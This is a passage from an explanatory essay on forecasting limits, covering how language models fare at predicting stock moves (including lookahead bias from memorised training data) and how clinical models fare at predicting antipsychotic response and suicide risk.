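Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, asked AI models to predict, for 598 earnings announcements by large US companies, which way the share would move relative to the market. Their AUCs for direction ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Ranking the same announcements by how volatile the share had been over the previous 20 days gave an AUC of 0.62 for falls of 5% or more.

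### Signals that fade with use

If traders remove predictability by trading on it, a signal should weaken once they learn about it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in 2016 on 97 variables that published studies had found to predict differences in returns between shares. They compared the returns from trading on each variable in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the period after publication.

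Returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower afterwards, so a signal that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned about 0.74% and then 0.42%. Most investors had not read the study during the gap, so the first drop mostly reflects luck in the original data, since researchers are more likely to publish variables that happened to do well. The further drop of 32 percentage points suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. Some of the returns remained after publication, and they fell less among shares that are expensive to trade, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies.

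Lopez-Lira and Tang report a faster decline in the 2025 version of their paper. They simulated a strategy that each day bought shares with good headlines and bet against shares with bad ones. Its annual Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. If it replaces all its holdings daily, it makes four trades for each pair of positions, so a cost of 0.085% per trade would wipe out the profit. They conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could use it.

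Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that investors' use of language models made prices more accurate. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Sharpe ratio measured over a few months is very noisy and the fall from first to last is only about twice its standard error. The largest drop also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots could explain at most the decline after 2022.

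Chatbot outages provide a better test, because they take the tool away for a few hours at times unrelated to the market. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023. Trading volume fell by about 10%. The drop began about half an hour after an outage started, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was sharper for companies with news that day. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during outages in 2023 and 2024.

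Trading can fall without prices adjusting more slowly, so *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* measures speed directly with variance ratios. The ratio here is the variance of a share's two-hour moves divided by twice the variance of its one-hour moves. It equals 1 if moves in successive hours are uncorrelated. If the market takes two hours to absorb news, a rise in the first hour tends to be followed by another in the second, which pushes the ratio above 1. A correlation of 0.1 between successive hours, for example, gives a ratio of 1.1. The study found that variance ratios rose during ChatGPT outages, so prices absorbed information more slowly without it.

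The study also found that share prices became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch for companies whose shares were more exposed to its use, but the gains peaked about 10.5 months later, around October 2023. Its explanation is that language models bring more information into prices but also lead many investors to make the same mistakes at once. This does not fit easily with the results for Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy, which kept weakening in 2024, although the two studies measure different things.

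Outages have become harder to interpret since 2023 because an investor who loses ChatGPT can switch to Claude or Gemini. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic of outages up to November 2025. To account for this switching, they separate outages at one provider from those that hit several, and focus on news released during outages that last past the market's close.

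There is also evidence that market prices still leave out a lot of public information. News is partly predictable from a share's characteristics. Didisheim (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, removes the predictable part and finds that the remaining "pure news" was more than twice as powerful as raw news at predicting monthly returns, and went on predicting them for up to 18 months. Investors reacted too little to negative and quantitative stories and too much to ambiguous ones that attracted a lot of attention. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, treat 12 OpenAI models released between 2021 and 2025 as summaries of the public text available at the time. The information the models had extracted from that text was linked to later returns, even after allowing for standard measures of whether a share is cheap. McLean and Pontiff's findings suggest that both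 effects will shrink now that investors can read about them.

### Language models as traders

Wang tested whether AI agents could profit from earnings announcements and from share-price falls of at least 3% after bad news. For earnings, an agent had to decide two trading days before the market's reaction whether to buy the share, bet against it or do nothing. For each of the 409 falls, it had to judge whether the market had overreacted. The agents read headlines, price histories and, before earnings, information such as rivals' results. Wang charged them trading costs and compared them with very simple rules.

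No agent beat the simple rules. Buying before every announcement earned an average of 0.18% per trade after costs, with an average gain of 0.71% in 2020 and an average loss of 0.33% in 2026. At three times the assumed trading cost, the overall profit disappeared. The agents mostly bought too, so they gained and lost in the same years. After bad news, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash judged 368 of 385 falls to be too large and bought 96% of the shares, which earned about as much as buying all of them. A logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model that used only numerical data, did at least as well as the agents before earnings announcements. Wang ran each model only once. Most were small and cheap, so stronger models might do better.

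The best result came from memory. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, only a company's ticker symbol and the dates of an announcement. It predicted the direction correctly for 57.9% of announcements, more than any agent that had read the headlines and the prices. Its accuracy was 59.2% for announcements from before its training data ended and 53.3% for the 137 later ones, which is within the range of chance for a sample of that size.

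A model can appear to have foresight because its training text includes articles written after the event. If someone asks a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its training text already covers the crash and the recovery. Finance researchers call this lookahead bias. In an ordinary historical test, they can prevent it by deleting later data, but they can't easily delete that data from a trained model. They can hide the company's name, as Wang did. On announcements from before its cutoff, the Gemini agent earned an average of 0.33% with the name visible and 0.01% with it hidden. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% with the name visible. Even with the name hidden, a model may recognise a famous crash from the price movements.

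In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury reports a similar collapse in a finance class at the University of Texas. A student group's strategy predicted the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly, then failed just past the model's training cutoff. Sury suggests asking models to score the language of a document instead, for example whether an executive hedges. This relies less on what the model remembers about the share, although later commentary may still influence its scores.

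Only live tests fully rule out memory, and so far the results are poor. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes Alpha Arena, which ran four two-week contests in US technology shares and gave eight leading models $10,000 each per contest. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. In one contest, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades and xAI's Grok made 158 under the same instructions. In 11 such public contests that the AI blog Flat Circle tracked, at least one model always made money, but the median model did so in only two. With many entrants and short contests, some model will usually make money even if none has any skill.

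Models do better at forecasting company results. In a benchmark run by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Trading on those predictions wouldn't necessarily be profitable, since the share price may already reflect the same expectation.

People can also improve the models' choices. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's market regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had four chatbots score the 35 shares in the main Spanish index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. On their own, the chatbots relied on outdated or invented figures and misunderstood financial measures, but they could beat the market when a person checked and corrected their reasoning. Ten months is a short test, and the results depend on the person as well as the chatbot.

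A trader has to forecast the direction of a price and also decide how much to bet. Bell and colleagues gave their front-page test to four AI models. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), Claude and ChatGPT were better than most people at guessing the direction of markets, but the basic versions of all four models bet too aggressively. The models correctly applied the Kelly criterion, a formula for the size of bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run, to a game with a biased coin, but they didn't use it for shares and bonds.

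Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money on an even-money bet with a chance p of winning. At a hit rate of 53.2%, that is 6.4%. After 100 such bets, the typical bettor is about 23% richer. A bettor with the same skill who stakes 20% each time typically loses more than half their money, because recovering from a 20% loss takes a 25% gain. Overconfidence may be part of the models' problem. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models expect recent trends in a share to continue, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. The models also gave ranges of likely returns that were too narrow, and a trader who underestimates the risk will bet too much.

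### Predictions that change the outcome

Traders' response to a forecast is one example of performative prediction. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave it a formal definition in 2020. In ordinary machine learning, the outcomes z come from a fixed probability distribution D. The forecaster chooses the model settings θ that make the average loss ℓ(z; θ), a measure of error, as small as possible. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model people are responding to, so it becomes D(θ). The loss that matters is the model's loss on the outcomes that it helps to bring about:

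performative risk of θ = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A forecast changes D(θ) for a share but not for a storm, although a storm may do less damage if people evacuate.

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the outcomes that follow from its own use:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ*).

A forecaster at a stable point who retrains on the latest data gets the same model back. That model may not have the lowest performative risk, because another model might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict.

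A share forecast is a self-defeating case. Suppose a certain kind of share would rise by $10 over the next month if nobody saw the rise coming. A forecaster publishes a predicted rise of θ dollars, and traders respond by buying until today's price has gone up by k × θ. The rise still to come is then 10 − kθ. The forecast is correct only if θ = 10 − kθ, which gives a stable point of

θ* = 10/(1 + k).

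If k is 0.5, a forecast of $10 leaves a rise of only $5. If the forecaster then predicts $5, the rise is $7.50, and after that $6.25. The forecasts eventually settle at $6.67. If traders respond more strongly, with k at 9, the stable forecast is only $1. As k grows, the stable forecast approaches zero, as in the market of Samuelson's proof. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when people's response to the model is weak enough, which in this example means k must be below 1. When k is 9, a forecast of $10 would be followed by a fall of $80, and each revision would overshoot by more than the last.

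A forecast that a bank will fail can be self-fulfilling. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank, which keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out the other $80,000. The loans are sound, but they would fetch only half their value in a hurried sale, so the bank can raise at most $60,000 quickly. If people expect the bank to survive, few withdraw their money and it survives. If a forecast of failure leads more than 60 people to withdraw, the bank fails. Both forecasts are stable because each comes true if people believe it. Real runs usually combine a self-fulfilling forecast with a weakness in the bank. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day after learning of its losses on bonds.

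CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that AI models could produce a similar loop in share prices. If many models buy shares of a kind that has recently done well, their buying raises the price, so the pattern looks successful in the data for the next round of training. The loop is more likely because models can easily test huge numbers of patterns, and some will look good by luck. The report does not estimate how often this happens.

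In simulated markets with a known fair value, language models can push prices toward that value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents that all used the same model, and prices stayed closer to fair value as the share of AI agents grew. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded most strongly against each mispricing and left the smallest errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the three models tested, left the largest. All three correctly judged whether the price was too high or too low. If they had shared a false signal, their trades would have moved the price away from fair value.

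## Psychiatry: uncertain measurement, mixed causes and rare outcomes

Psychiatrists have no agreed record of a patient's condition comparable to a share's closing price. Two of them can interview the same patient and reach different diagnoses, and one diagnosis can cover people whose illnesses have different causes. Suicide, the outcome they most want to forecast, is also rare, so even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag people who will not die by suicide.

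### How far clinicians agree

Psychiatrists define most disorders by symptoms, because no blood test or brain scan can confirm depression or schizophrenia. They ask patients about their mood, sleep and beliefs, and compare the answers with a list of criteria. Researchers mostly use the criteria in the DSM, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association. Before publishing DSM-5, the fifth edition, in 2013, the association ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient.

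The trials measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30. If they assigned those diagnoses at random, they would agree on about 58 patients, 9 with depression and 49 without. If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. They then agree on a diagnosis of depression in only 15 patients, half of the 30 that each clinician diagnosed. Someone who assumed that the second clinician would never diagnose depression would also be right about 70 patients.

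Major depressive disorder had a kappa of 0.28 in the field trials, a level officially labelled "questionable". Florian Seemüller, a psychiatrist in Munich, called the reliability of the criteria very disappointing in his contribution to *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual. Clinicians agreed more about some other conditions, with kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.50 for schizoaffective disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder.

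According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, the trials for DSM-III and DSM-IV concentrated on reliability, while those for DSM-5 concentrated on whether the criteria were workable and useful in the clinic. Some of the disagreement between clinicians comes from how they interview patients, and they agree more when they work through the same fixed questions. A meta-analysis cited in *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* found kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 for one such structured interview. Researchers often use structured interviews, so a model may learn from more consistent diagnoses than those made in an ordinary clinic.

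### One label, many illnesses

Even if clinicians always agreed on who had major depression, their patients could still differ widely. A DSM-5 diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations of symptoms qualify. Two patients can have the same diagnosis and only one symptom in common. They may also have become ill for different reasons, one after losing a job and the other with a strong family history and no obvious trigger.

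Huntington's disease shows how well doctors can predict an illness that has a single known cause. It usually begins in middle age and causes involuntary movements, dementia and often depression. The cause is a short DNA sequence that repeats too many times in one gene. Anyone with 40 or more repeats will become ill if they live long enough, only some people with 36 to 39 will, and anyone with 35 or fewer will not. A blood test at 20 can therefore predict an illness that begins at 45. The age at which symptoms start is harder to predict, because the number of repeats accounts for only about 50% to 70% of its variation.

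Neurologists can define Huntington's disease by its cause, so everyone with the diagnosis has the same fault in the same gene. Nobody has found a comparable cause for depression or schizophrenia. Geneticists have linked both to hundreds of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, and even identical twins often differ in whether they develop schizophrenia.

### Predicting who will respond to an antipsychotic

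Doctors choose antipsychotic drugs largely by trial and error. By some definitions of response, more than half of patients who have relapsed do not improve enough on treatment. If a model could identify those patients in advance, doctors could try another treatment sooner.

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested how well such models work on new patients. They used five international trials that had assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo. One trial enrolled teenagers, one older adults, one adults in their first episode, and two adults with chronic illness. The trials had 1,513 patients with symptom ratings at the start and after four weeks. The models forecast remission at week four, meaning ratings no worse than mild on a core set of symptoms. About 34% of patients reached remission, with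 rates ranging from 24% among older adults to 47% among those in a first episode.

Chekroud and colleagues gave their algorithm 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine results, and whether the patient received the drug. The algorithm was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors towards zero.

The forecasts were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model correctly identifies as not having it. A model that forecast no remission for anyone would be correct for 66% of these patients, but with a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

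| Patients used for the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

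A balanced accuracy of 0.54 is almost useless to a doctor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 54%, and 34 of 100 patients will remit, the model forecasts remission for about 49 patients. About 18 of those 49 remit, so a patient forecast to remit has about a 38% chance of remission, compared with 34% for the whole group. Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern with three other definitions of improvement and with a random forest, an algorithm that can detect more complex relationships. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) quotes Chekroud as saying that many such models are "good at predicting the past".

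One of three explanations Chekroud and colleagues discuss for the models' poor predictions is that patients may have differed too much between trials. A schizophrenia diagnosis covers both teenagers in an early stage of illness and people who have been ill for decades. But the models also did poorly across the most similar trials. The three pairs of trials with results above chance all involved adults, and those results did not hold up consistently under other definitions of improvement.

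Missing information is another possible explanation. The trials did not record patients' social circumstances, which have helped to predict outcomes in first-episode psychosis, or how their symptoms changed from week to week. Chekroud and colleagues see little evidence that adding brain scans or genetic tests would improve the forecasts.

The outcome may also depend on the setting. A trial's recruitment methods and treatment protocol are the same for all of its patients, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn what effect they have. The five trials were fairly uniform because a single drug company funded them all. Ordinary clinics vary much more, so the prospects for everyday use are worse if this explanation is right.

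### Later tests

In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler reason for the failure, that 217 predictors were too many for about 1,500 patients. Among 184 columns of random numbers, about nine will appear related to remission at the usual 5% significance level. A model that uses those columns will predict remission less accurately in new patients.

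Hieronymus and colleagues tested this with 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive. They kept only 33 predictors (the 30 items of the symptom scale, age, sex, and whether the patient received the drug), then added 184 columns of random numbers to bring the total back to 217. The elastic net's balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54. A random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104 random columns. The training and test sets both included patients from all the trials, so differences between trials could not have caused the drop.

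With the 33 predictors and a combination of five algorithms, balanced accuracy was 0.60 after training on 384 patients and 0.63 after training on 4,384. It reached 0.68 in three further, unseen trials. Having too many predictors could therefore explain the earlier failure by itself, though other causes may have contributed. For the elastic net, all five single-trial results that Chekroud and colleagues reported fell within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues would expect with or without the random columns. That range is wide because the test groups were small.

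Hieronymus and colleagues call even 0.68 "far from being clinically useful". Some of the models' predictive skill may also be trivial, because patients who start close to the cut-off for remission need to improve less to reach it. About 30% of the patients in the 18 trials had no rating at week four, mostly because they had dropped out, so the models were trained only on those who stayed.

In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample to the finding that such models fail outside their own trial. They trained models on 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and 323 Europeans in a first episode of psychosis, and tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy in predicting remission at three months was 63.5% in one direction and 65.7% in the other, and it stayed at about 65% with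 only eight or nine predictors. Accuracy differed by sex, ethnicity and medication, so the average may overstate how well the models work for some patients.

Their other results suggest that the models' skill comes from the persistence of symptoms. Patients who are very ill in January tend to be fairly ill in April, much as today's temperature is a fair guide to tomorrow's. In the other group, the models forecast patients' symptom scores at three months with a correlation of about 0.4 or more. Forecasting who will improve is much harder. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.20, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 2% to 4% of the variation.

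Estimating a patient's current condition is also easier than forecasting it. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, trained a model on 366 hospital patients to estimate the current severity of their depression from five measures: general functioning, two personality traits, physical complaints, and emotional abuse in childhood. In nine other groups of patients, the average correlation between estimated and measured severity was 0.60, and it was never below 0.48. So psychiatric models can carry over from one clinic to another. But this model estimates only current severity, and Richter and colleagues regard forecasting the response to treatment as a harder problem still to be tackled.

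In simulations by Hieronymus and colleagues, a few hundred patients were enough to detect a strong, simple relationship between a predictor and an outcome. Researchers have looked for such relationships in symptoms, blood tests and genes for decades, with modest results. Hieronymus and colleagues conclude that any that existed would probably have been found by now. Any remaining relationships are likely to be weak or complicated, and researchers will need many more patients to find them.

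### Choosing between drugs

A doctor prescribing an antidepressant needs to know which drug will suit the patient best. A model can forecast improvement well without helping with that choice. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of improving on either of two drugs, and another has a 30% chance on either. A good model will tell the two patients apart but give the doctor no reason to prefer either drug. The systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) found that most studies did not formally separate signs that a patient will do well on any drug from signs that a patient will do better on one drug than another.

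Some studies have looked for effects specific to one drug. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* (2026) trained a model on brain scans to predict who would respond to ketamine. The model did no better than chance on patients who had received only saline, so it was probably not just identifying people who would have improved anyway. On ketamine patients from other sites, it had a balanced accuracy of 60% and an AUC of 0.65.

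The most encouraging result so far comes from PETRUSHKA, a tool developed at the University of Oxford to help choose an antidepressant. It combines predictions based on a patient's clinical and demographic details with the patient's own preferences, particularly about side effects. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) reports a randomised trial comparing the tool with usual care in Brazil, Canada and the UK. More patients in the PETRUSHKA group were still taking their antidepressant at 8 weeks, and the group's depression and anxiety were better at 24 weeks. According to University of Oxford (2026), this is the first clinical prediction tool in mental health shown to be effective.

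The trial was not double-blind and was missing a lot of data, both of which, its researchers say, limit the validity of the results. The trial also cannot separate the value of the forecasts from the value of asking patients what they want. A patient who avoids the side effects they most dislike may keep taking the tablets even if the forecast of their response is inaccurate. Andrea Cipriani, the first author of the trial report, told HCPLive (2026) that the big challenge for such tools is to make predictions for people outside the group used to build them.

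### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

Remission is common enough that researchers can train a model on hundreds of examples. Suicide is rare even among people at high risk, so a positive test result is less likely to be correct than one from an equally accurate test for a more common outcome.

Of 10,000 patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals, about 50 will die by suicide within a year. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 25 of the 50, along with 5% of the 9,950 patients who will not die by suicide, which is about 497 people. Of the roughly 522 patients it flags, 25 die by suicide, or 4.8%. The other 25 suicides occur among the 9,478 patients it classes as low risk.

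This proportion, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, is the test's positive predictive value. It follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)).

The bracket is the positive likelihood ratio, here 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10. The odds before the test are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A positive result raises them to 10 to 199, which is a probability of 10 ÷ 209, or 4.8%. This roughly tenfold increase in estimated risk is useful to a clinician, but the patient still has about a 95% chance of surviving the year.

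For half of the flagged patients to be true cases, the test could raise only 25 false alarms among the 9,950 survivors, which would require a specificity of about 99.75%. A forecast that no patient would die by suicide would be right for about 99.5% of patients, compared with about 95% for the test, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a test for a rare outcome.

The same test performs very differently in groups with different base rates. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculate how many flagged people would go on to have the predicted outcome if a test had a likelihood ratio of 10. For suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01%, only 0.1% would. The share rises to 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the base rate is 2%, and to 66%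 for repeated self-harm after such treatment, where the base rate is 16%.

Predicting over a shorter period lowers the base rate further. About 6.5% of people discharged from psychiatric hospitals harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks, when staff could most easily act on a warning.

Study design can make a test for a rare outcome look more useful than it would be in practice. Case-control studies compare people who have had the outcome with people who have not, often in equal numbers. With equal numbers, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a positive predictive value of 91%, compared with 4.8% when 0.5% of people have the outcome. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* (Liang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 for a model tested on patients with schizophrenia in one Chinese hospital. A third of those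 patients had harmed themselves, and at that rate about 66% of the model's flags would be correct. On a ward where 2% of patients harmed themselves, about 7% of the flags from a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

Rare outcomes also leave researchers with few cases to test on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, followed 602 young people with depression for 30 days after treatment. Thirty of them attempted suicide, and only nine of those 30 were in the test set. In the model's high-risk group, 20% of patients made an attempt, against 3.6% of the others. Those percentages fit 3 patients out of 15 and 6 out of 166, so one more attempt in the high-risk group would have raised its rate to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%. Sun and colleagues call their model a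 proof of concept and not evidence that it is ready for the clinic.

### Fifty years of trying

For decades, clinicians have used questionnaires and scoring systems to assess suicide risk. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (2019) cites a meta-analysis of 53 samples in which 5.5% of the patients rated high-risk died by suicide over an average of more than five years. Most of the suicides were among patients rated low-risk, because that group was much larger.

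In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 50 years of research on risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved. Most studies had examined one risk factor at a time, and Franklin and colleagues recommended machine learning, which can combine many weak signals. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (2026) still describes prediction with existing tools as marginally better than chance.

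Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 machine learning studies available by April 2025, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms for suicide had an average AUC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. At a base rate of 0.7% a year, 6% of the people they flagged would die by suicide. For self-harm, the AUC was 0.80 and 17% of flags would be correct. Case-control studies made the self-harm algorithms look much better, with an AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 46% in the studies that followed people over time.

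Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the older scales and are too inaccurate for screening patients or deciding who gets treatment. Most people who die are in the low-risk group, and most people in the high-risk group would receive intensive care they may not need. The evidence is also weak. Only 3 of the 53 studies they included had a low risk of bias, and they excluded another 48 because those studies reported too little information.

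### A better-calibrated tool

Seyedsalehi and Fazel, Oxford researchers who build suicide risk tools, object to judging such tools by their positive predictive value. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), they argue that a tool should give a probability instead of sorting patients into high and low risk, so that clinicians can choose a threshold that suits each decision. A probability is useful only if it is well calibrated, and many studies of suicide models have concentrated on classification rather than calibration.

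The group's newest tool, OxMIS2, estimates the chance that a person with severe mental illness will die by suicide within 12 months. Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues built it from Swedish national registers (*Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, 2026). They fitted one model for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, using data on 48,373 people, 422 of whom died by suicide, and another for bipolar disorder, using data on 61,684 people, 357 of whom died by suicide. The models are ordinary logistic regressions with 11 and 9 predictors, such as sex, previous self-harm and a recent hospital stay.

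Yu and colleagues then applied the models, with their coefficients fixed, to more than 80,000 patients in Finland. The AUC was 0.68 for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 0.77 for bipolar disorder, close to the Swedish results of 0.69 and 0.81. Predicted and observed risks typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the average risk was only 0.5% to 0.7%, and they caution that a rare outcome always produces small absolute errors.

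Both models overestimated the risk for the fewer than 2% of patients with predicted risks above about 3%, so Yu and colleagues cap the tool's output at 5%. The Finnish test is also easier than one in a country like Brazil would be, because Sweden and Finland have similar health systems.

The registers lack much of what a clinician would ask about, including suicidal thoughts, hopelessness and recent crises. Yu and colleagues intend the tool to support clinical judgement and propose using it to direct low-intensity help, such as more frequent follow-up and better safety planning. They acknowledge that its positive predictive values are low and say it still needs testing to find out whether it improves decisions or patient outcomes.

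### Why the two camps disagree

The Oxford group and Spittal and colleagues agree on most of the numbers and differ mainly over what to do with them. Spittal and colleagues mention an American study in which the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Only about 0.3% of those high-risk patients died by suicide in that period. Supporters of such models could cite the first result, and critics the second.

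In the example of 10,000 discharged patients, the risk was 4.8% in the flagged group and about 0.26% in the rest. Help that is worth offering at a risk of 0.26%, perhaps a follow-up phone call, should go to everyone without a test. Compulsory admission would need a risk far above 4.8%, so a flag cannot justify it. The test can improve a decision only when the help becomes worth giving at a risk between 0.26% and 4.8%. Yu and colleagues similarly report that using OxMIS2 had a net benefit at lower risk thresholds, compared with treating everybody or nobody.

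The shortage of treatment is the strongest argument for ranking patients. According to *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* (2023), which introduced a related Oxford tool, most health systems cannot offer everyone who self-harms the recommended treatment, such as 8 to 12 sessions of individual therapy. If a service filled 522 places by lottery from the 10,000 patients, it would reach two or three of the 50 who would otherwise die. If it used the test to fill them, it would reach 25. A lottery is a weak comparison, though, because clinicians already prioritize the patients who seem to need help most.

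Spittal and colleagues reply that several treatments reduce repeated self-harm without first sorting patients by risk, and that using a cut-off would deny them to the half of future cases who score below it. In a simulation they discuss, cognitive behavioural therapy became cost-effective once a test with 95% specificity had a sensitivity of at least 36%, which the pooled algorithms exceed. They are not persuaded, because with such a strict cut-off, few people are treated and more cases are missed than found. They also worry that a low score falsely reassures staff and that scoring distracts them from basic care.

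Both sides also lack evidence about which patients therapy would help most, which matters for choosing whom to treat. Those patients may not be the ones at highest risk, just as knowing who is most likely to recover from depression does not show which drug works better. A trial comparing clinics with and without the tool would directly measure its effect on patients.

### When treatment hides the outcome

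When staff use a suicide model to prevent deaths, the records can make the model look less accurate. In the same example, suppose that staff contact all 522 flagged patients and prevent 10 of the 25 deaths that would otherwise have occurred among them. The records will show 15 deaths in this group, so the positive predictive value falls from 4.8% to 2.9%. Sensitivity falls from 50% to about 38%, because 15 of the 40 recorded deaths are in the flagged group.

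If engineers retrain the model on those records, it will give this kind of patient lower scores because they appear safer than before. Staff may then withdraw the help that was protecting them. This is performative prediction again, but here the forecast is meant to change the outcome.

Existing records have the same problem even where nobody has used a model, because clinicians already treat the patients who worry them. A register therefore shows how often people died with the care they received, but not how often they would have died without it.

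In OxMIS2, recent treatment with antipsychotics or antidepressants was associated with a higher risk of suicide in people with bipolar disorder. One likely reason is that doctors prescribe more to people who are more seriously ill, so the association does not show that the drugs cause harm. Adding lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe partly to prevent suicide, did not improve the model. If lithium protects patients but doctors tend to give it to those at higher risk, the two effects could cancel out in the data.

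### What guidelines advise

Guidelines in several countries now advise against using risk categories to decide who gets care after self-harm. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment after each episode. The professional should build a relationship with the patient, work out with them why they harmed themselves, and make sure they are offered the care they need. Australian and New Zealand psychiatrists have also published guidance against allocating treatment by predicted risk.

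American advice is more mixed. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen patients for suicide risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all behavioural health patients over 12 about suicidal thoughts. The recommendations apply to different settings, and asking about current thoughts is a different task from predicting a death by suicide.

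Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change the guidelines to accommodate machine learning. They favour assessing every patient who has self-harmed, treating the risk factors that can change, such as substance use or relationship problems, and offering follow-up care that trials have shown to work. *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry* (2026) similarly describes risk assessment as clinical formulation, in which the clinician builds an explanation of one person's situation instead of adding up a score.

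Spittal and colleagues suggest another use for AI, helping to identify the risk factors that a particular patient could change. Many of these are far more common than suicide, so a model would have many more cases to learn from and raise fewer false alarms for each correct flag.

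## Telling an unpredictable domain from a poorly modelled one

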